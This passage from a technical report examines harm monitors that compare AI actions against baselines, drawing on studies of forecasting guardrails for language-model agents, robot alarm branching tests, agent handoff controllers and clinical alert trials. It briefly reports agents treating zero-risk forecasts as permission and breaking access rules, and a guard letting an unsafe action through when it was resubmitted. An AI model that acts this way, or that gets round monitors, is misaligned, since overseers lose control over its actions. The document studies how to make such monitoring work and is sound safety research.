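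All three simulators would match the trial data perfectly. Replaying events is convincing when the random numbers represent physical conditions that would be the same under both actions, but much less so when they only fill in for unknown biology. A language model used as a world model has a similar problem, because fixing its random seed controls how it picks words and doesn't hold events in the world constant.

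A monotonicity assumption can reduce the range to a single value. The harm is zero if the action never turns a good outcome into a bad one, and *p* − *q* if it never turns a bad outcome into a good one. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) proves a similar result for networks of yes-or-no events in which every link runs in the same direction. The assumption Straitouri and colleagues made about shortlists had the same effect.

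Assuming that an action never makes anyone worse off is risky in a harm monitor, because that is what the monitor is supposed to check. The assumption is true of Treatment 1, which either cures or does nothing, but it would make the monitor miss the allergic deaths under Treatment 2. A trial can refute the assumption, as the results from the second blood-test group do, but can't confirm it. Sawant and Stensrud prefer average utilities partly because counterfactual comparisons often depend on assumptions that no experiment could test.

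A causal model replaces the general assumption with more specific ones. The harm of 0.1 for Treatment 2 comes from assuming that robustness and allergy occur independently. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be zero. The model leaves this uncertainty but shows what to measure. Doctors could test for the allergy in a trial's untreated group and see how many allergic patients survive. If half of them do, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

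An auditor who watches an AI act can only narrow the harm implied by its world model to a range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that this is true even if the model correctly predicts the effects of every action. To get the exact figure, the auditor would need access to the model itself.

### Testing forecasts for software agents

For software agents, the world model is often a language model, as in SafePred. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasts from such models help. Its forecaster also checks an action's consequences against safety policies, without an explicit baseline, but a forecast of the baseline could fail in the same ways.

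The main experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received no forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast before acting but did not have to follow it. In the third, a guard checked each eligible action, blocked those it rated too risky and returned them to the agent for revision. Four language models each served as both agent and forecaster. The table gives scores out of 100 on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows that limit which tools and information the agent may use. Each cell lists the safety score first, then the task completion score.

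| Agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Enforced forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Enforced forecasts improved safety for all four agents, although two of them completed noticeably less of their work. Optional forecasts made two agents less safe. The pattern was the same when the Qwen agent had a different model as its forecaster.

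The results were worse on IS-Bench, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Enforced forecasts raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered it for the other three agents by between 0.6 and 7.1 percentage points. None of the four is among the strongest current models, so better forecasters might get better results.

Enforcement also increased the average digital task's use of tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) to about 850,000, which is 6.3 times the 135,000 used without forecasts. Household tasks used 3.2 times as many tokens as they did without forecasts.

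Optional forecasts failed partly because agents seldom used them well. The agents requested at least one forecast in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, depending on the model. They usually changed their next action after a forecast, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action never exceeded 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to act. One filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded an access-rule violation.

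Enforcement can fail too. In one household task, the guard stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first. The simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guard scored the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action even though the strip was still live.

#### Forecasts get worse further ahead

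Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven forecasting models could predict, on recorded runs, whether a particular later step would break a rule. The forecasts extended up to six steps ahead in digital tasks and three in household ones. For several models, risk recall, the share of risky steps that the forecaster flags, fell sharply after the first step, even where overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments.

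Accuracy hides a forecaster's failure to predict risks because most steps are harmless. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a forecaster that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero. When a monitor compares an action against a baseline, it misses harms if the forecaster overlooks risks that follow the action, and it raises false alarms if the forecaster overlooks risks that follow the baseline.

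The recorded runs contain only what followed the action the agent took, so they can test only the forecast for that action. A designer could test the baseline forecast too by running the baseline in a copy of the agent's environment.

#### Why corrupted forecasts still seemed to help

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues altered the enforced forecasts before they reached the Qwen agent or the guard:

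| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety remained higher than without forecasts even when the explanation was replaced with irrelevant text. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use what the forecasts contain. They are probably right about the explanations, but the replacement kept the forecaster's original verdict of risky or safe, so the guard could still block the right actions. The result also varied by model. For Gemini, irrelevant text lowered both safety and completion compared with normal forecasts.

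Reversing the judgement gave the highest safety score because the agent finished hardly any work and so broke few rules. With Gemini, the same change gave a safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

The sandbox let the action run harmlessly in a separate copy of the environment, replacing forecasts with observed results. It raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made little difference for the other two agents tested. Knowing exactly what one action does can't prevent a violation several steps later.

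### Patients who leave the baseline

Medical records present a different difficulty, because patients whose baseline is no treatment often start treatment later. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) call this "treatment drop-in" in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, and it happened to some patients in the QRISK3 data. A common remedy is to stop counting patients once they start treatment, but this works only if starting treatment is unrelated to their prognosis. Doctors usually start treatment because a patient is getting worse, so the same illness affects both who gets the drug and who dies, a problem known as confounding by indication.

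Suppose 1,000 patients begin untreated, and 400 of them get worse. Doctors give a drug to 300 of the 400 and to none of the 600 stable patients. Of the 100 worsening patients left untreated, 50 die, as do 60 of the stable patients. The death rate among untreated patients is 110/700, or about 16%. But if nobody had received the drug, 200 of the 400 worsening patients would have died along with the 60 stable patients, a death rate of 26%.

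If 20% of patients would die when everyone gets the drug, the drug prevents 60 deaths per 1,000. A monitor that uses the 16% as its no-treatment baseline would calculate that the drug raises the risk by 4 percentage points. With a margin of 3 points, it would raise a false alarm at every prescription.

#### Testing predictions for a strategy few patients followed

The same problem affects tests of prediction models. A model that correctly predicts a 26% risk of death without treatment will look wrong if it is compared with the untreated patients, of whom 16% died. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, call this comparison the subset approach and offer a replacement.

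Their method stops following each patient when the patient departs from the treatment strategy under study. It then gives more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those it dropped. The weight is one divided by the estimated probability that a patient with that medical history would have kept to the strategy. In the example, a worsening patient had a one-in-four chance of staying untreated, so each of the 100 who did counts as four. The weighted number of deaths is 50 × 4 + 60 = 260, which recovers the 26%.

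Keogh and Van Geloven ran simulations in which they knew the true performance, and found that the weighted method measured it correctly as long as its assumptions held. When they broke those assumptions, the method was still less biased than the subset approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

If doctors had treated all 400 worsening patients, the data would include no untreated patients like them, and no weighting could show what happens to such patients without the drug. As with the Covid-19 estimates, missing data on why doctors treated some patients and not others would also bias the result.

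Keogh and Van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the US waiting list for a liver transplant between 2014 and 2019. They predicted each person's three-year risk of dying or leaving the list because of worsening health, with and without a transplant.

| | No transplant | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 54.1% | 11.7% |
| Observed risk divided by predicted risk | 0.98 | 1.06 |
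| C-index | 0.749 | 0.561 |

The c-index is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients has the bad outcome first, so guessing scores 0.5. The model predicts average outcomes well both with and without a transplant. It ranks patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, but little better than guessing by their risk after one.

A monitor could therefore trust the average benefit of about 42 percentage points much more than the estimate for one patient. When predicting outcomes without a transplant, the model also tended to overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones, which would exaggerate the benefit for the sickest patients. Even good predictions of the risks with and without a transplant leave the counterfactual harm uncertain. By the bounds above, between 0% and 11.7% of these patients would have a bad outcome with a transplant but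 not without one.

Estimates can also vary with the statistical method. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) used records from New Zealand to estimate how much lowering high blood pressure would reduce the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The median risk fell from 4.9% to between 3.2% and 4.5%, depending on the method, and both extremes came from methods designed to estimate causal effects. The estimated reduction therefore ranged from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, so a monitor with a margin of 1 point could flag an untreated patient under one method but not under another.

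### Which baselines are hardest to estimate

The table ranks the four baselines within each domain by how hard it is to estimate their average risk, from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest). The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence so far and may differ for particular systems.

| Baseline | Vehicles and robots | Software agents | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default continuation | 1: the policy is known and ordinary operation supplies plenty of data | 2: a copy of the agent can continue in a sandbox, but people and outside services can't be copied | 1: records show the results of usual care directly |
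| Inaction or safe default | 2: the physics of braking is simple, but the reactions of other traffic are not | 1: saving a draft changes very little, and a sandbox can check it | 3: few severely ill patients go untreated, and those who do are unusual |
| Human reference | 3: averages are available, but results in one situation depend on the assumed skill and reaction time | 3: people can perform sample tasks, but records of careful work are scarce | 2: hospitals can record unaided decisions, though not both outcomes for one patient |
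| Best available course | 4: the monitor must search many manoeuvres and predict how others respond to each | 4: the possible actions are open-ended | 4: many sequences of treatment are rare or untried |

The best available course ranks last as a baseline in every case because the monitor has to estimate the harm from many alternatives, and picking the lowest estimate makes the baseline look safer than it is.

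Better evidence can change which baselines are easiest to estimate. A good placebo-controlled trial makes "no treatment" one of the easiest medical baselines, at least for patients like those in the trial. The difficulty also depends on the time horizon. The outcome of an agent's draft is easy to forecast for the next minute but much harder for the next month, when it depends on whether anyone reads the draft.

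## Setting the alarm threshold and testing whether alarms help

A monitor can forecast an action and its baseline perfectly and still cause harm if its alarms trigger a poor response, as when an emergency stop injured more people than steering past the fallen tree would have. The most direct check is a branching test. Testers save the complete state of a simulation and let the system carry on, then restore that state and run each alternative from it, such as stopping or handing over control. Every branch starts from the same state, so any difference in outcome comes from the action or from chance, and repeating each branch shows how much is chance. Branching also shows the baseline's outcome, which ordinary logs never contain.

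### Robots restored to the same moment

*RESCUE* tests alarms on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions, using 1,562 runs and 128,340 branches. The simulator saves its state every eight or ten steps. From a saved state, *RESCUE* tries both letting the robot's control model continue and running a short scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lowers and releases anything it is gripping, draws back and returns control to the model. It tries each response at least four times, with small random disturbances to the arm, and up to 16 times where the result is close. A state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%.

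The number of recoverable failures depended heavily on the response. OpenVLA-OFT, a control model, failed 66 tasks on a benchmark that alters the robot's usual working conditions. In 14 of these failures, the robot could recover from at least one saved state by continuing. Allowing the scripted recovery as well raised the number to 34. The chance to recover ended early, at a median of step 44 out of 220 with continuing and step 64 with the script.

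With a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the script did worse than continuing. Of 87 failures, 41 were recoverable with the script, compared with 51 when the robot continued. The usefulness of an alarm timed to the last recoverable moment therefore depends on how good the assumed response is, as it does for a least-restrictive filter.

#### How many false alarms a robot can afford

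The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and try again. Stopping a run that would have failed saves the rest of its running time, but stopping one that would have succeeded requires a reset and another attempt. *RESCUE* measures every penalty in resets and assumes that the running time of a typical successful run is equivalent to 0.1 of a reset.

Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail, *D* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *c* the running cost per step. If a failing run ends at step *T_f* and the monitor flags it at step *t_d*, the average saving per run is

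p × D × c(T_f − t_d)

Now let *f* be the false-alarm rate among runs that would have succeeded. A false alarm costs one reset plus *C*, the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. Against that, the robot skips the rest of the interrupted run, from the alarm at step *t_fa* to its natural end at step *T_s*. The average loss per run is

(1 − p) × f × [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

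Setting the saving equal to the loss gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × D × c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

*RESCUE* gives these figures for OpenVLA-OFT with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Runs that fail, *p* | 13.72% |
| Failures flagged, *D* | 87.9% |
| Running cost per step, *c* | 0.1 / 97 ≈ 0.00103 resets |
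| Failing runs: average step at alarm, step at end | 133, 220 |
| False alarms: average step at alarm, step at natural end | 61.9, 116 |
| Cost of completing a task without a monitor, *C* | 0.2972 resets |

A correct alarm saves 87 steps, worth 0.0897 resets. A false alarm costs 1 + 0.2972 − 0.0558 = 1.2414 resets, which cancels the savings from about 14 correct alarms. The break-even rate is therefore

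f* = (0.1372 / 0.8628) × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.2414 ≈ 1.01%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In every 100 attempts, it stopped about 12 failing runs, which saved 1.1 resets, and about 6 successful ones, which added 7.8. The net increase of 6.7 resets, spread over the 80 tasks completed, is 0.08 resets per task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would add resets overall if its false-alarm rate exceeded about 3%.

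These limits are so strict because stopping a failure early saved only time. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, in which the robot ran out of steps. If each correct alarm also prevented damage worth one reset, the saving would rise from 0.09 to 1.09 resets and the break-even rate from 1% to about 12%, so the same monitor would be worth using. A harm monitor can be useful despite far more false alarms than a monitor that only saves time, provided its alarms come early enough to prevent the harm.

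#### What a monitor has to beat

How well a monitor appears to perform also depends on what testers compare it with. *RESCUE* ran 15 tests in total on five monitors. On conventional measures of detection and timing, 61 of 75 verdicts favoured the monitors. None of the 15 tests showed a clear saving over never intervening, though five showed a clear saving over random alarms raised equally often.

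However, beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor helps. The testers also reversed the scores of the monitor that looks for a lack of movement, and this inverted monitor beat random alarms in all four of its tests. Random interruptions are so disruptive that even a bad monitor can improve on them. It is fairer to compare a monitor with what the operator would do without one, which is usually the default continuation.

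The conventional measures overstated performance partly because the failures were timeouts. Every failed run lasted 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The lack-of-movement monitor ranked a failure above a success 98% of the time over whole runs, but 64% of the time when the testers used only the early part of each run.

Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the excess penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor showed a clear benefit on the two main test sets. All the tests ran in simulation, and real robots can break things or respond late. The penalty for a reset is also an assumption, but the lack-of-movement monitor still lost when the testers varied the penalty assigned to a successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets.

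### Agents that fail because of the interruption

For software agents, an interruption can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev and colleagues measured this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. Let *p* again be the share of tasks that fail without the monitor. The recovery rate *r* is the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, and the disruption rate *d* is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The monitor changes the success rate by

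p × r − (1 − p) × d

so it helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

One monitor, a small language model, ranked failing runs above successful ones about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38% when the monitor undid its actions. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage points under the same monitor.

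The monitor did better on simulated household tasks, because the agents usually failed without it. In a pilot with 50 tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so the monitor could help only if the agent failed more than 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, the monitor raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying any monitor. But 50 tasks with an 11% success rate provide only five or six successes from which to estimate the disruption rate, so the operator needs repeated runs and should leave room for error.

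On the document questions, the Qwen agent succeeded 57% of the time without a monitor, 51% with one, and 49% when the testers interrupted at random just as often. Most of the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. Even perfectly predicting which tasks would fail could have raised success by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result could have added 7 to 11 points, if the operator could always tell which result was better.

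#### Alarms that only recognise hard tasks

A monitor can also score well without using any information about the run it is judging. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied coding agents that tried to fix reported software faults. A score based only on how often other models failed at each fault ranked failures above successes 92% of the time. Monitors that read the agent's work did so about 62% of the time. More than 99% of these comparisons paired runs on different faults, so a score could do well just by reflecting how hard each fault was.

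An alarm that mainly identifies a hard task is a poor reason to retry, because the retry will probably fail too. Shi and Assunção recommend comparing runs on the same fault, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies a stricter version by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. Shi and Assunção tested fairly simple monitors, so stronger ones might learn more. Comparing an action with a baseline from the same state reduces the effect of task difficulty, which raises both forecasts and mostly cancels out.

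#### Predicting what the intervention would achieve

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, used branching to measure how much a monitor loses by predicting the wrong thing. They replayed an agent's run to a chosen point in a simulated household task. From that point, they let the agent continue in one branch, handed the task to an expert planner in another and quit in a third. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for handing over and for each step. Regret was the best branch's score minus the score of the branch the monitor chose.

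They then trained monitors that were identical except for what they learned to predict:

| Prediction target | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.51 |
| Score from continuing | 0.45 |
| Score from handing over minus score from continuing | 0.15 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.12 |
| Score from handing over | 0.09 |
| Scores from both continuing and handing over | 0.07 |

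Predicting failure did badly because a high risk can require opposite responses. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46%. In another 48%, quitting was best because not even the expert could finish the task. Making the probabilities more accurate doesn't separate the two groups if the states stay in the same order. In one test, a standard correction cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret unchanged.

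The third row shows how using the net difference can lead a monitor to the wrong response. If continuing would score −1 and handing over −0.9, the difference favours handing over, although quitting would be better than either. With three or more possible responses, a monitor needs a forecast for each one.

The online test used 300 new tasks and a real handoff to a stronger model, GPT-5.4. A monitor that predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task at the start gave a 40% success rate.

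This is good evidence that an overseer can interrupt less and achieve more, but the gain depends on the setting. The controller's average score was 0.02, barely above the −0.01 for quitting every task after one step. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better handoffs and how much from quitting at better times. In offline tests on other benchmarks, regret fell by 0.08 on science tasks, 0.03 on mathematics and 0.02 on document questions, though the last figure is statistically uncertain. The overseen agents were also small models.

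Branching doesn't have to use a lot of compute. Running a handoff branch as well as a continuation took about twice as long as running the continuation alone. In a separate experiment, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the forecasts were least certain, kept 92% of the gain.

### Testing alerts on patients

A hospital can't repeat a patient's treatment with a different drug, so it tests alerts in two stages. The first is a silent trial, which *AI as an intervention* describes as running a model in the background without influencing care. The system scores real patients and records when it would have raised an alert, but staff don't see the results. The hospital can then estimate how many alerts to expect, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* suggests, and compare the recorded alerts with what happened to the patients.

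A silent trial is also a good time to compare baselines, because the alerts haven't yet changed the care that the records describe. But there is no standard way to run a silent trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Trials at two hospitals may therefore not be comparable.

Nobody acts on a silent alert, so a silent trial can't show whether the alerts help. To find out, researchers compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with patients whose doctors don't, preferably assigning the groups at random. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, made this comparison on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Every ward began with silent alerts, and groups of wards switched to visible ones in random order. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports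 that screening significantly reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days.

Some hospitals turn the alerts on and compare the periods before and after. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares 14,254 hospital encounters after an alert became visible with 86,884 from before. It also uses models trained on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened without the alert. A before-and-after comparison costs less than a randomised trial, but any other change between the periods can look like an effect of the alert.

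#### A trial of red alerts in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult, the Kenyan tool with green, yellow and red alerts. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers (trained clinicians who are not physicians) at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group.

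After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate reversed direction and favored fewer treatment failures. It ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so the trial rules out a large effect on treatment failure but not a modest benefit.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the tool's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Sound advice can still interrupt a visit that didn't need it, so the 4% isn't a false-alarm rate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision to follow or ignore it justified in only 28% of cases, so some of the possible benefit may have been lost after the alert.

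The tool seems to have placed only a modest burden on staff. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer. The language model cost about four US cents per patient.

It is hard to detect differences in rare harms with trials like this. Hospitalisation or death affected 0.4% of patients without the tool and 0.3% with it. A simple trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. Most operators will have to combine smaller trials with reviews of individual cases, and watch for serious injuries after the monitor goes live.

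### Choosing a baseline and margin from logged cases

An operator who has tested the available responses can use logged cases to choose between baselines. The operator first scores the same states under all four baselines, using the same world model and only the information available at the time, either during a silent trial or on old records. For each state, the operator stores the proposed action, the five forecasts (one for the action and one for each baseline) and the four verdicts.

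If each baseline's limit is its own risk plus a common margin, an action that exceeds one limit also exceeds every lower one. In the fallen-tree example, steering past sets off one alarm, stopping sets off two, and holding course sets off three. Reviewers can therefore sort cases by the number of alarms and spend most of their time where the baselines disagree.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases on which all four baselines agree. The baselines share a world model, so if it overlooks a pedestrian behind the tree, all four can be wrong. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers check 90 of those and find two missed harms. The operator should count those two as about 20 among the 900.

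#### What a margin says about costs

A margin implies a price for interruptions. If an alarm replaces the action with the baseline, an interruption costs *k* and an injury costs *L*, the alarm is worth raising when

(r_a − r_b) × L > k

so the ideal margin is *k*/*L*. A margin of 10 injuries per 1,000 situations therefore treats one interruption as being as bad as a hundredth of an injury. If an injury costs $200,000, that is $2,000 per interruption, which is a lot for a short delay. At $20 per interruption, the margin would be 0.1 per 1,000.

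Few forecasts are accurate enough for such a small margin. If the action and the baseline were really equally risky, random errors would set off an alarm nearly half the time. The formula also assumes that the system carries out the baseline after an alarm. If the system responds in some other way, *r_b* should be the risk under that response.

When forecasts are imperfect, the operator can choose the margin by counting mistakes in the reviewed cases. In this invented example, the operator tries three margins for one baseline. The last two columns show the total penalty for all mistakes, with each false alarm counting as 1.

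| Margin | Missed harms | False alarms | Total if a missed harm costs 5 | Total if a missed harm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 150 | 170 | **350** |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | **110** | 560 |
| 20 | 22 | 10 | 120 | 1,110 |

If a missed harm is five times as bad as a false alarm, 10 is the best of these margins, but 5 is better if a missed harm is 50 times as bad. Missed harms also vary in severity, so a death should get more weight than a bruise. The operator should find the best margin for each baseline this way and compare the baselines at those margins. Using 10 for all of them would favour whichever baseline suited that margin.

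The final comparison needs cases that were not used to choose the margins. In *RESCUE*, the testers set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but a monitor that used the robot's internal activations had an average false-alarm rate of 26.5% on new runs. When they instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. An operator who gets that result should look for a better response before a better monitor.

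### Requiring two baselines to agree

An operator troubled by false alarms could require two baselines to agree before the monitor raises one. With a common margin, an action then has to exceed the higher of the two limits. This table applies the rule to the delivery vehicle's three proposals, with the margin still at 10:

| Baselines that must agree | Limit | Steer past (20) | Stop in lane (30) | Hold course (60) |
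|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best course and human reference | 25 | No alarm | **Alarm** | **Alarm** |
| Inaction and best course | 40 | No alarm | No alarm | **Alarm** |
| Inaction and human reference | 40 | No alarm | No alarm | **Alarm** |
| Default continuation and any other | 70 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The last row is the dangerous one because the default continuation never flags holding course. If both baselines in a pair must agree before an alarm is raised, the pair misses everything that either baseline misses. Pairing the default continuation with any other baseline therefore blocks the alarm about the most dangerous proposal, so any such pair still needs the absolute cap on risk.

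Accepting any two of the four means no single baseline has a veto. The limit is then the second lowest, which is 25 here, so the verdicts match those of the human reference alone. A different baseline may set the limit in other conditions. In fog, for example, stopping could set it if it were safer than human driving.

Requiring baselines to agree before raising an alarm helps when the forecast for one of them is wrong. When the forecasts are exact, it only selects one of the existing limits. In the earlier example, an underestimate of 8 injuries under the human reference caused a false alarm about steering past. Requiring the inaction baseline to agree would have prevented it, because stopping injures 30.

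Requiring two baselines to agree before raising an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than two independent comparisons would, because both comparisons use the same forecast for the action. Suppose two baselines each injure 15 people, the action injures 20, and each of the three forecasts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Comparing the action with one baseline produces a false alarm 24% of the time. Requiring agreement lowers this to 11%, whereas independent comparisons would lower it to about 6%. For an action that injures 30, requiring agreement increases missed harms from 24% to 37%.

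That trade-off may suit automatic blocking, where a false alarm can ruin a task, but it is a poor one for human review. The operator can send a case for review, if there is time, when one baseline raises an alarm, and let the monitor act by itself when both do. With the best course and the human reference as baselines, steering past goes to review because only one flags it, while the monitor can act on stopping or holding course because both flag them. If the flagged action is stopping in the lane, an emergency stop would only repeat it, so the vehicle needs another response, such as pulling off the road.
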